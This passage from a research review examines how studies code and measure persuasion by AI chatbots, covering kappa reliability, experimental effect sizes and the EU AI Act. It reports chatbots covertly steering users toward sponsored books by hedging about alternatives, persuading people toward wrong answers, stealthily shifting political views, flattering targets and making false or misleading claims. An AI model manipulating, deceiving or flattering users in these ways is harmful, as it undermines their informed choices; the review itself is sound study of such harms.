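Salvi and colleagues did not simply count how often each code appeared. For each conversation, they calculated a differential:

differential = share of sponsored descriptions with the code − share of non-sponsored descriptions with the code

Suppose a chatbot recommends ten books in one conversation, two of them sponsored. It links both sponsored books to the user's tastes, but only two of the other eight, so the differential for Personalization is 100% − 25%, or +75 points. If it doesn't hedge about either sponsored book but hedges about six of the other eight, the differential for Active Hedging is 0% − 75%, or −75 points.

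This calculation provides the comparison that a single transcript usually lacks. The same model describes all the books to the same user, so a chatbot that praises every book equally gets a differential of zero for Positive Amplification. Because the software chose the sponsored books at random, they were on average no better than the others.

In the persuasion condition, the differential was +96 points for Positive Amplification, +65 for Personalization, +43 for Embellishment and +33 for Social Proof. Hard Fabrication was rare, at +3. The models used Active Hedging (−55) and Understated Description (−42) mainly on books without a sponsor. With the "Sponsored" label, the pattern was nearly the same, except that the models sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. When the models had to avoid detection, the differential fell to +33 for Personalization and shrank to −38 for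 Active Hedging and −8 for Understated Description.

Some difference between the two sets of descriptions was inevitable because the instructions told the models to make sponsored books "significantly more attractive" than the others. The instructions left the method open, so the differentials show which methods the models chose, but not how often a chatbot would treat products unequally without being told to.

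The LLM coders also received information about which books were sponsored, with instructions to ignore it. If it influenced them, they would have coded more praise in the sponsored descriptions and more hedging in the others, which would have made the differentials larger. Such errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 96 points, but they could matter for a gap of three. Salvi and colleagues could have ruled this out by hiding the sponsorship information from the coders.

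### Which codes went with sponsored choices

The next step was to see whether participants chose sponsored books more often when a code's differential was larger. In simplified form, the regression was:

probability of a sponsored choice = baseline + β₁ × differential₁ + … + β₁₁ × differential₁₁

The baseline depends on the condition and the model. Each β is the change in probability when a differential goes from 0 (equal treatment) to 1 (the most unequal treatment possible). Salvi and colleagues reversed the sign of the disparagement differentials, so a positive β always means that favouring the sponsored books was associated with more sponsored choices.

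Active Hedging was the strongest predictor of a sponsored choice, at 20.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 31.0). The model predicts that a conversation in which the chatbot hedges about every ordinary book and no sponsored one is 20.9 points more likely to end with a sponsored choice than an otherwise similar conversation in which it hedges about both kinds equally. Understated Description followed at 18.9 points (7.7 to 30.0) and Personalization at 11.8 (3.8 to 19.8). The other eight codes showed no significant association.

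Positive Amplification was one of those eight, with an estimate of −8.0 points and an interval from −22.4 to 6.5. Almost every conversation gave the sponsored books praise that the others didn't get, so there were few conversations without this contrast to compare, and the estimate doesn't show that praise fails to persuade. Salvi and colleagues recognise this ceiling effect, but still conclude that the models persuade more by diminishing the alternatives than by enhancing the sponsored books. The regression can't support that ranking, because if praise raised sales in every conversation, its effect would be in the baseline and no coefficient would show it.

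The coefficients may also help explain why the subtle chatbots' rate of selling sponsored books was 20.5 points lower than in the ordinary persuasion condition. The differential for Understated Description shrank by 34 points, and multiplying 0.34 by that code's coefficient of 18.9 accounts for about 6.4 points of the drop. The same calculation gives about 3.8 points for Personalization and 3.6 for Active Hedging. With all eleven codes included, Salvi and colleagues attribute 11.8 of the 20.5 points to the change in strategies.

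All of these coefficients are associations, not causal effects. The study randomly assigned participants to conditions, but the model's hedging depended on the conversation. Suppose a user asks for a quiet novel about grief, and the sponsored book is the only one of the five that fits. The chatbot can truthfully warn that the others are thrillers, but the user would probably choose the sponsored book even without the warning. Hedging and sponsored choices would then be correlated even if hedging had no effect. An experiment could test whether it has one by telling some chatbots to hedge and others not to.

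Description length also complicates the result. In the persuasion condition, descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than the others. When Salvi and colleagues added word count and several other measures of wording to the regression, the coefficient for Active Hedging fell to 14.2 points and the one for Understated Description fell to 17.0. No code remained significant after correction for multiple tests, although these two came close (adjusted *p* = 0.060 and 0.054). A description that gives no reason to be interested is usually short, so it is hard to tell whether participants were responding to the lack of enthusiasm or the lack of information.

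### What the new codes add

Salvi and colleagues say that their promotional codes largely match existing frameworks from research on social influence, while their disparagement codes cover behaviour that those frameworks don't address. The promotional codes therefore give some support to reusing existing categories, and one even keeps Cialdini's term, Social Proof. The match may exist because chatbots really do promote books in familiar ways, or because the researchers already knew the existing categories and had them in mind as they read, even though open coding starts without a preset list.

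The older lists have no equivalent of the disparagement codes, but the behaviour may not be new. Salespeople have long talked down rival products, and a human bookseller on commission could hedge and understate in the same way. The experiment had no human booksellers, so it can't show that disparagement is more typical of AI than of people. The gap in the older lists probably has more to do with the situations their makers had in mind, such as a father who wants his son to study. He makes one request and has no competing products to describe.

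A coder with an inherited list might still have caught some of the hedging. For example, the Framing label in the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues could cover a discouraging caveat. But it could also cover glowing praise, so the coder would have put two opposite kinds of treatment under one label.

Understated Description is the best argument for reading the transcripts before choosing categories. A flat sentence about a novel contains no persuasion technique, so a coder looking for techniques would rightly leave it uncoded. It influences the choice only when it appears beside an enthusiastic description of another book. Even so, coders who start from the transcripts won't automatically find such patterns. Salvi and colleagues noticed this one because they had decided to code each book separately and compare the results. Other forms of AI influence may be missing from existing taxonomies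 for similar reasons.

### How far the codes can travel

Much of the codebook may apply only to the task it was built for. Sponsorship Legitimization requires a sponsor, Negative Contrast requires several options, and the two fabrication codes require a catalogue to check claims against. Very few of the codes would apply to the depression reply. Even the 20 million fellow sufferers would not count as Social Proof, which in this codebook concerns the popularity and reception of books. Active Hedging and Understated Description might transfer to other conversations in which a chatbot presents several options, such as medical treatments, universities or election candidates, but researchers would have to test this.

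Earlier inductive work had the same limitation. When researchers asked people to write and sort their own strategies for three situations, the main groups were direct and rational appeals, manipulation, exchange and threats. Claims of expertise formed a separate category in one situation, a negotiation, so a study of only the other two might have left that category out.

New codebooks also make studies harder to compare. The +33 points for Social Proof among the AI booksellers can't be compared with the 59% that Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues found in persuasive replies, because the first number is a gap between two sets of book descriptions, the second is a share of whole replies, and the definitions differ. Jones and colleagues use another scheme, with 14 categories, for their advisers. If every team made its own list, research on AI could end up with as many overlapping lists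 as research on human persuasion.

Combining the two methods could limit this. Coders could apply an inherited list first and then open-code a sample of the passages left unlabelled. In the bookselling transcripts, this would have kept a standard definition of social proof and still drawn attention to the flat descriptions. The sample should also include some labelled passages, because coders may have given a passage an inherited label that fits it badly.

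## The case for measuring effects and text features instead

Even a codebook that fitted chatbot transcripts perfectly would describe only what chatbots write. Researchers who want to know how far chatbots change people's minds can measure this directly by asking people for their opinions, randomly assigning them to a persuasive or neutral conversation, and asking again. The difference between the groups is the effect of the persuasion, and nobody has to decide whether a sentence counts as social proof or evidence.

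These researchers still want to know why a conversation worked, so they study features they can count, such as factual claims, or deliberately vary, such as the length of a chatbot's messages. Varying a feature is especially useful because it supports causal conclusions, which the bookselling study couldn't draw about hedging.

### Holding an AI to human speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, targets rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people than the control chat did. The AI figure adds the AI's reported lead over the human groups to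 those groups' scores.

| Persuaders | Who they were | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition | 8.3 |
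| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | Six models from four companies | about 12.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the target, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to be statistically significant.

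Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI's message length and speed. It normally wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly. Under the limits, it wrote about 55 words and took 92 seconds to reply, much like a debater. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and the coached debaters tied with it (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Because the researchers imposed the limits themselves, they could conclude that the AI's lead depended on how much it wrote and how fast. They changed both at once, so they couldn't separate the effect of length from that of speed.

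The researchers think the lead comes from information. The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims also predicted the effect better than word count when both were in the same model.

The tie suggests that claims aren't the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that the coached debaters made only about 4.6. The relationship between claims and persuasion was roughly logarithmic, so equal ratios should have equal effects. If cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 reduced its effect by 4.2 points, the debaters, with 4.6 claims, should have been about 3.6 points behind the AI with 12. They tied, so they must have made up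 the difference in some way that counting claims doesn't measure.

### Facts against named strategies

In those experiments, the researchers instructed every AI persuader to provide information when discussing policy, a choice based on an earlier test of several strategies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. One was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and others each described a strategy from research on persuasion.

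The basic prompt moved people by 8.3 points. The prompt to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, more than any other strategy. Two well-known strategies did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the target's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Giving the model information about the target added only about 0.4 points, though many people fear this will make AI persuasion much stronger.

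Prompts that produced more claims also tended to persuade better, with an average correlation of 0.76. That figure is very uncertain because there were only eight prompts (the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99). Across all the experimental conditions, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, or 75% among models that their developers had trained further.

This is good evidence that clever psychological tactics are not the main explanation for AI persuasion. It is weaker evidence against tactic labels, because the eight prompts are named tactics. "Provide facts and evidence" is very close to evidence-based persuasion, a label in Poungpeth and colleagues' audit. But Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the tactic at random, so they didn't have to find it in a transcript afterwards.

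Counting claims is also a form of coding, because someone has to define a fact-checkable claim and find every one. In this study, GPT-4o did most of the counting, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. A codebook with one fairly concrete category is much easier to apply than one with 40, but coders can still make mistakes.

### Counting confident words

Some text features are simple enough for a computer to count from a word list. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used such counts to explain the results of a quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers chose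 the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders.

Liu and colleagues counted three kinds of words in the chats: hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", and maximizers such as "completely" and "totally". They then estimated how much of Claude's advantage passed through each kind:

indirect effect = (how much more Claude used the words) × (how much the words predicted compliance)

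For maximizers, this was 0.15 × 10.40, or about 1.5 percentage points, roughly a fifth of the gap between Claude and the human persuaders. Claude used fewer hedges and boosters than people did, but neither predicted compliance, so they didn't help explain the gap.

The result for maximizers has not held up well. DeepSeek v3 used them more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer maximizers than human persuaders and was still more persuasive, and adjusting for all three kinds of words did not reduce its advantage. Word lists also ignore context, so even a perfectly reliable count can be a poor measure of conviction. "I'm completely sure" and "I'm not completely sure" each contain one maximizer, but only the first expresses confidence.

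### Asking which text sounds more persuasive

Another approach uses human judgement without the categories. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) introduces Persuasive-Pairs, a dataset of 2,697 short texts, such as headlines, debate remarks and appeals for donations, each paired with a language model's rewrite. Three people judged which text in each pair used more persuasive language, and whether the difference was marginal, moderate or heavy. They could not rate the texts as equal, so the scale has six points.

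Pauli and colleagues argue that people find such comparisons easier than assigning detailed categories. The judges' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.61, which is respectable but not obviously better than what coders achieve with labels. The researchers had 15.9% of the annotations redone because annotators failed checks or agreed too little with the others, and this quality control probably raised the figure.

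A model trained on the ratings can score new pairs, and its scores showed differences that a list of tactics could easily miss. Language models tended to make persuasive texts sound less persuasive when asked only to paraphrase them. When the instructions described the model as a tabloid journalist, its paraphrases usually sounded more persuasive than the originals.

However, these ratings measure how persuasive a text sounds, not whether it changes minds. A dry message full of statistics may sound less persuasive than an emotional appeal and still change more minds, as the experiments on information suggest. Pauli and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings don't explain what makes one text sound more persuasive than another. They suggest adding rhetorical categories to find out, which would bring back the labels.

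### The same technology, a tenth of the effect

Measuring effects is also difficult because the results depend heavily on the setting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled comparisons between LLMs and human persuaders, found that contextual factors explained much of the disagreement between studies. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) showed that effects can differ greatly between settings even within a single sample.

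In one study, researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and other familiar features, and recruited 3,160 people to use it for eight weeks. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, for example about jobs or personal finances. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot throughout. At the end, some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, the kind most experiments use.

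One open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of stealth persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of about 21 and 1 percentage points, respectively.

The main reason is that the chatbot had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. This was after Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. They estimated the effect on people who did receive the persuasion by dividing the average effect by the increase in exposure, which was 51 percentage points:

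0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark is a much weaker treatment than a debate. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 per open conversation.

Timing probably explains part of the difference too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some people had last seen a stealth argument weeks before the survey. Among people whose last opening for the subject came within a day of the survey, the estimated effect of exposure was 0.14. Other evidence suggests that effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their targets again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

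Covert persuasion isn't always weak. In the bookselling experiment, chatbots that tried to hide their steering still sold far more sponsored books than a search page did, perhaps because every customer had come to choose a book. An effect size depends on the model, topic, audience and moment, so researchers can't apply it from one setting to another.

The field experiment still supports measuring effects. A coder could have found arguments about basic income in both the stealth and the open conversations, and might have labeled them the same way, without learning that one treatment worked ten times as well as the other. But explaining the result also required checking the transcripts for how often the chatbot raised the subject and how much it wrote.

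### Informing and manipulating

An effect size also can't show whether a chatbot informed people or manipulated them. Suppose two chatbots each raise support for a policy by ten points, one by explaining sound evidence and the other by frightening people with invented statistics. An experiment that records only opinions would produce the same result for both.

In the quiz study, Claude beat the human persuaders at steering people towards both right and wrong answers. It raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one, compared with people who took the quiz alone. Liu and colleagues could tell whether Claude was steering people towards right or wrong answers because quiz questions have correct answers, which many political questions don't.

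Fact-checking can help because the conditions that made models more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments often made them less accurate. For example, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% with other prompts. The false claims may be a side effect of making so many claims, since telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. Targets are unlikely to notice the false claims themselves. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied.

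True statements can manipulate too. A chatbot can frighten an anxious person by accurately describing a very rare risk, or mention only the studies that favour one side, and a fact-checker would find no false claims.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They define manipulation as influence that exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. They also distinguish outcome harm, which comes from what a person ends up believing or doing, from the process harm that only manipulation causes, which comes from how the persuader influenced them.

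Outcome harm and process harm can occur separately. El-Sayed and colleagues describe an AI that uses good reasons to persuade someone to eat more healthily, after which the person develops an eating disorder. This is an outcome harm without a process harm. A chatbot might also persuade a smoker to quit by lying about the results of a medical test. A study of effects would record a success because the smoker is healthier, but the chatbot has still manipulated them.

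El-Sayed and colleagues recommend paying more attention to process, partly because outcomes are hard to predict. For example, advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. The manipulative methods they list include social conformity pressure, false authority, threats and stirring up negative emotions, and several of these resemble the older persuasion categories. So anyone studying process harm needs something like a taxonomy.

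Such a taxonomy won't settle every case. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames clients about their bodies. A coder could label the two parts separately, but would still have to decide whether the session as a whole was manipulative.

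### Techniques and effects in European law

The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if they have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must thereby cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

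All of these conditions must be met, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A system therefore doesn't break this rule just by having a large effect on behaviour, or by using a manipulative technique that does no serious harm. A randomised experiment is a good way to show that people made decisions they would not otherwise have made, but it can't show that the system used a prohibited technique, so somebody also has to examine what the system did.

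The techniques in the Act don't correspond to Cialdini's principles or any other list coders use. A chatbot that truthfully mentions a book's popularity uses social proof, but this alone would hardly count as purposeful manipulation. The Act doesn't define "subliminal techniques". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, official guidelines describe them, based on the Act's text, as working below conscious awareness and able to bypass a person's rational defences. Investigators can use persuasion labels to find suspicious passages, but not to establish a violation.

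The next prohibition, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. The system must still have the objective or effect of distorting behaviour and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An investigator therefore needs to know about the target as well as the words, but most codebooks record nothing about the target.

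### Which questions need tactic labels

Experiments are better than tactic labels for finding out how far a chatbot changes opinions, whether it does better than a person, how long the change lasts, and whether shorter messages would weaken it. Researchers don't need labels to answer these questions, and using them would add a source of error. Labels may not help predict the results either, since named strategies were poor predictors of donations in the charity conversations.

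To study a chatbot's methods of persuasion, however, researchers need to define those methods and have a way to recognise them. They need to do this for fear appeals to learn whether chatbots frighten users who are already anxious, and for manipulation to learn whether a chatbot manipulates its users, whatever the size of the effect.

Even experiments on tactics need some coding. Moral reframing did badly when researchers told models to use it, but this could mean either that the tactic is weak or that the models carried it out badly. To find out which, someone has to read the replies and judge whether they contain moral reframing at all.

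## Whether human coders agree on AI text

Labelling a reply as moral reframing is useful only if a second coder would usually apply the same label. Coders often disagree about chatbot transcripts, but they also disagree about human conversations, so any agreement figure for AI text needs a baseline from human conversations.

### Agreement on human text

In *Persuasion detection in conversation* (Gilbert, 2010), coders applied Cialdini's principles and some extra categories to 37 transcripts of hostage negotiations. According to AcaWiki's summary of the thesis, three people labelled each utterance and ranked the labels if several applied. In the first round, their average kappa was only about 0.41 for transcripts of more than 200 utterances.

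The coders then revised the scheme. They removed some categories, including "reason", which had been hard to apply, and added "other" for any persuasion that Cialdini's principles didn't cover. They also improved the definitions and became more consistent about labelling persuasion by the hostage takers as well as the police. In the second round, the average kappa rose to 0.78. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the task was also easier, because "other" let the coders agree that a remark was persuasive without agreeing on how it persuaded.

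Persuasion was rare even in these transcripts, appearing in 5 to 20% of utterances, so a short transcript might contain only a handful of cases. AcaWiki's *A microtext corpus for persuasion detection in dialog*, which summarises a later paper on the same corpus, reports that fewer than 12% of the 18,847 utterances contained persuasion. The researchers had chosen hostage negotiations because text messages and chat rooms contained even less persuasion.

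An average kappa doesn't show how agreement differs between principles. *Believe Me—We Can Do This!* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2011) reports agreement for each tactic separately. Eight trained coders labeled blog posts from 2004 using a list that combined Cialdini's principles with Marwell and Schmitt's tactics. The table shows the tactics closest to Cialdini's principles, except for liking, which has no separate tactic in the list.

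| Cialdini's principle | What the coders looked for | Passages | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment and consistency | A mention of keeping promises or commitments | 53 | 0.84 |
| Social proof | Popular opinion used as support | 114 | 0.80 |
| Reciprocity | A mention of returning a favour or an injury | 55 | 0.72 |
| Authority | An appeal to bosses, experts or trend-setters | 57 | 0.63 |
| Scarcity | A mention of rarity, urgency or opportunity | 11 | 0.40 |

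Agreement was also low at first in this project, with a kappa of 0.4 in a pilot run. The coders confused expressing an opinion with trying to persuade, and often couldn't tell whether a blogger meant to persuade anyone. They also couldn't decide whether "smoking is dangerous" was aimed at a belief or an attitude. Anand and colleagues then told them to mark only blatant attempts at persuasion. Agreement on whether a post was persuasive at all rose to an alpha of 0.84, but only 457 of 25,048 posts met the stricter standard.

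The four coders of *Persuasion for Good* did two rounds of practice exercises on five conversations and reached an alpha above 0.70 for every category. Five conversations contain only about 50 persuader turns, so the coders probably saw few examples of the rarer strategies.

Trained coders can therefore reach agreement of about 0.7 to 0.8 for many categories on human text, but often only after a poor first attempt and after trimming the scheme. Comparing results from a first attempt at coding AI transcripts with results from these finished schemes would be unfair.

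### AI replies and Reddit comments

The audit by Poungpeth and colleagues offers the most direct comparison because expert annotators used the same list of techniques to label samples of AI replies and Reddit comments.

| Average kappa | 53 AI replies | 65 Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Macro (every technique counts equally) | 0.597 | 0.906 |
| Micro (all labelling decisions pooled) | 0.847 | 0.912 |

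The annotators had only a little more trouble with the common techniques in AI replies than with those in the comments, since the micro averages differ by only 0.065. The macro averages differ much more, but most of that gap must come from rare techniques, where one or two labels can decide the score.

Suppose one annotator finds a technique in a single AI reply and the other never finds it. They agree on 52 of the 53 replies, but kappa is 0 because chance agreement is also 52 out of 53. If both had marked that reply, kappa would be 1. With 20 techniques in the macro average, each such dispute would lower it by 0.05, so about six would produce the whole gap of 0.31. Six disputes would hardly change the micro average, which pools 2,120 yes-or-no decisions if the annotators considered all 40 techniques for each reply.

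Kappa is undefined for techniques that neither annotator marked, so researchers can either leave them out of the average or count them as perfect agreement. Poungpeth and colleagues don't say which they did. If neither annotator marked 25 of the 40 techniques in the Reddit sample and those counted as 1, the macro average would be 0.906 even if the other 15 averaged only 0.75.

Length could also affect agreement. A long reply contains many sentences that might fit one of 40 definitions, while a one-line comment often contains one obvious technique or none. If the AI replies were much longer than the comments, their length alone would have made them harder to label. The annotators also seem to have labelled the comments second, after practising on the AI replies.

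All four figures measure agreement after the annotators had met to discuss their disagreements. Poungpeth and colleagues don't report how well the annotators agreed when working independently. Agreement was probably lower then for both kinds of text. This makes the 0.597 more worrying, because discussion usually clears up oversights and misreadings. The remaining disagreements probably involved definitions that allow two reasonable answers.

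Poungpeth and colleagues prepared a standard for judging LLM coders by counting a technique as present if either annotator had marked it. This makes persuasion look more common than it would if both annotators had to agree.

The comparison doesn't show that text is hard to code just because an AI wrote it. The two people who coded the AI booksellers' descriptions reached a macro average of 0.87, using short units and categories designed for that text. A better test would give coders AI and human messages of similar length, in random order and without telling them who wrote each one, and calculate kappa before the coders discuss their choices.

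### Fourteen categories for AI advisers

Jones and colleagues report a more detailed reliability check. Their advisers argued for assigned answers to questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts. One question was whether a sealed jar of flies gets heavier when the flies land. To find out how the advisers persuaded people, the researchers read sample transcripts and listed 50 candidate strategies, some for the adviser and some for the person being persuaded.

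Two trained raters independently coded 141 conversations for all 50 strategies. The researchers dropped three strategies that neither rater had marked. They also dropped one conversation because two of the six LLM set-ups coding the same sample failed to process it, leaving 140. They kept the 25 strategies with adequate reliability and merged related ones into 14 categories. A category counts as present if any of its strategies appears anywhere in the conversation.

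The table gives the raters' kappa for each category. The last two columns show how often an LLM coder later found the category in the full set of 3,563 conversations when the persuader was an LLM and when it was a person.

| Category | What it covers | Kappa | LLM persuader | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Calculations or step-by-step mathematical logic | 0.68 | 45.1% | 12.5% |
| Principle | Appeals to scientific or logical principles | 0.59 | 31.0% | 8.1% |
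| Analogy | Comparisons with another domain | 0.61 | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| Authority | Appeals to experts, research or institutions | 0.56 | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| Acknowledgement | Validating the target's point before correcting it | 0.63 | 57.2% | 25.1% |
| Flattery | Complimenting the target's intelligence or reasoning | 0.53 | 32.7% | 3.4% |
| Personal engagement | Asking about the target's experiences or hobbies | 0.63 | 9.5% | 0.8% |
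| False statements | False claims, faulty reasoning or faulty maths | 0.76 | 50.9% | 49.3% |
| Misleading statements | Irrelevant facts, omissions, misdirection or misapplied principles that mislead | 0.36 | 36.6% | 24.6% |
| Concession | The persuader gives up or changes position | 0.48 | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Probing | The target asks for evidence or clarification, or tests the argument | 0.62 | 51.1% | 42.3% |
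| Disagreement | The target rejects or contradicts the persuader | 0.60 | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Opening statement | The target begins by stating a position | 0.84 | 54.4% | 81.4% |
| Opening question | The target begins by asking or rephrasing the question | 0.86 | 48.6% | 34.2% |

The ten persuader categories have an average kappa of 0.58, close to the audit's 0.597 for AI replies. The raters agreed no better about the human targets' probing (0.62) or disagreement (0.60) than about most of the AI's strategies. They agreed much more on the two opening categories, which require them to read only one message. The type of judgement and the amount of text seem to affect agreement more here than who wrote the text.

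Merging strategies makes agreement easier. Two raters may disagree over whether "can you show me?" asks for evidence or for clarification, but both will count it as probing. The kappas may also be too high because Jones and colleagues used the same 140 conversations to choose the reliable strategies and to measure their reliability. Some strategies may have stayed in the scheme because the raters happened to agree on this sample. Testing the chosen strategies on new conversations would give a fairer estimate.

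### How 96% agreement becomes a kappa of 0.48

For concession, the two raters agreed on 96% of the conversations, yet kappa was only 0.48. A round-number example gives the same two figures. Imagine 100 conversations:

| | Second coder says yes | Second coder says no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder says yes | 2 | 2 |
| First coder says no | 2 | 94 |

The coders agree on 2 + 94 = 96 conversations. Each says yes to four in total, so the probability that both say yes by chance is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, and the probability that both say no is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9232:

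kappa = (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) ≈ 0.48

If the category had been common, with both coders saying yes to 48 conversations and no to another 48, the same 96% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92.

As Jones and colleagues point out, low base rates explain why kappa is so much lower than percentage agreement, but they don't make the low kappa misleading. In the example, when one coder finds a concession, the other agrees only half the time. Anyone studying concessions needs to know this, and the 96% agreement rate obscures it because nearly all of the agreement is on conversations in which neither coder found a concession.

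A kappa based on so few cases is also very imprecise. It would rise to 0.65 if the second coder had marked one of the two concessions that only the first coder had marked, and fall to 0.26 if the second coder had missed one of the two that both had marked. A category this rare needs a much larger sample, or one to which researchers have deliberately added likely cases. The same problem may explain the alpha of 0.40 for scarcity in the blog posts, where the main coder found only 11 passages.

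Very common categories have the same problem. If both coders said yes to 94 of 100 conversations and no to two, and each alone said yes to two more, kappa would again be 0.48. This affects chatbot studies because many chatbot replies contain some reasoning or evidence. When a category is almost always present, counting how often it occurs in each conversation is more informative than marking it present or absent.

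### The persuaders nobody checked

All 140 conversations in the reliability check came from the third experiment, in which GPT-4.5 was the persuader. Jones and colleagues compared LLMs with people using labels from the fourth experiment, where the persuaders were GPT-5 and human participants. They acknowledge that nobody checked how reliable those labels were for either GPT-5 or the human persuaders.

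Coding errors are likely to differ between GPT-5's messages and those of the human persuaders. GPT-5's messages had a median length of 237 characters, compared with 56 for the humans' messages. The researchers also developed the categories from conversations with LLM persuaders, and they warn that the list may miss strategies typical of people. If so, human persuaders will seem to use fewer strategies than they do.

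Some differences are probably too large for these errors alone to explain. For example, GPT-5 used maths in 59% of its conversations, while people did so in 13%. Smaller differences are less certain, especially for flattery, where the raters' kappa was only 0.53. Across all four experiments, the LLMs flattered their targets in 32.7% of conversations and people did so in 3.4%. But most of the flattery came from GPT-4.5, which flattered in 40% of conversations on the questions used in both comparisons, while GPT-5 did so in only 8%. If the LLM coder wrongly coded one in twenty GPT-5 conversations as containing flattery, that would account for the whole gap between GPT-5 and people.

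These figures also show that flattery can't explain much of GPT-5's 18-point lead over human persuaders in the fourth experiment. Even if flattery turned every failure into a success, using it in 4.6 percentage points more conversations could add at most 4.6 points to the lead.

Flattery was still the best predictor of success within the LLM conversations. With all the strategies in one model, the odds of persuading someone who had disagreed were 1.83 times as high if the LLM flattered them. But a compliment such as "you're spot on!" may be a response to a target who has already changed their mind. To reduce this problem, Jones and colleagues looked only at the persuader's first message and took account of how the target had opened the conversation. The odds ratio was then 2.49. For example, if an LLM succeeded two times out of three without flattery, this ratio would correspond to about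 five times out of six with it.

Random coding errors usually make an association look weaker, so the low kappa doesn't by itself undermine the result. But as with hedging among the AI booksellers, only an experiment that randomly assigns flattery could show that it has an effect, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

Misleading statements had the lowest kappa, but they were the only other strategy that predicted success in the joint model, with an odds ratio of 1.58. The coding errors may not be random here, because a coder who reads the whole conversation can see whether the target accepted a doubtful point, and may be more inclined to call the point misleading if the target did. The association disappeared when the researchers looked only at first messages.

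### Which categories coders can agree on

Anand and colleagues found that coders generally agreed more on tactics that were closely tied to particular words. Alpha was 0.85 for appeals to duty and 0.89 for associations with the traits of a good or bad person, but only 0.60 for redefinition, which presents an issue through an analogy or metaphor. For instance, the coders disagreed about whether calling someone a criminal was a metaphor or a value judgement.

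However, coders can agree about familiar words and still mistake their purpose. Anand and colleagues used the tactics to predict which posts were persuasive and found that some combinations involving "reason" predicted that a post was not persuasive. In 65% of these cases, the blogger used the language of cause and effect to explain events in a story, without trying to persuade anyone.

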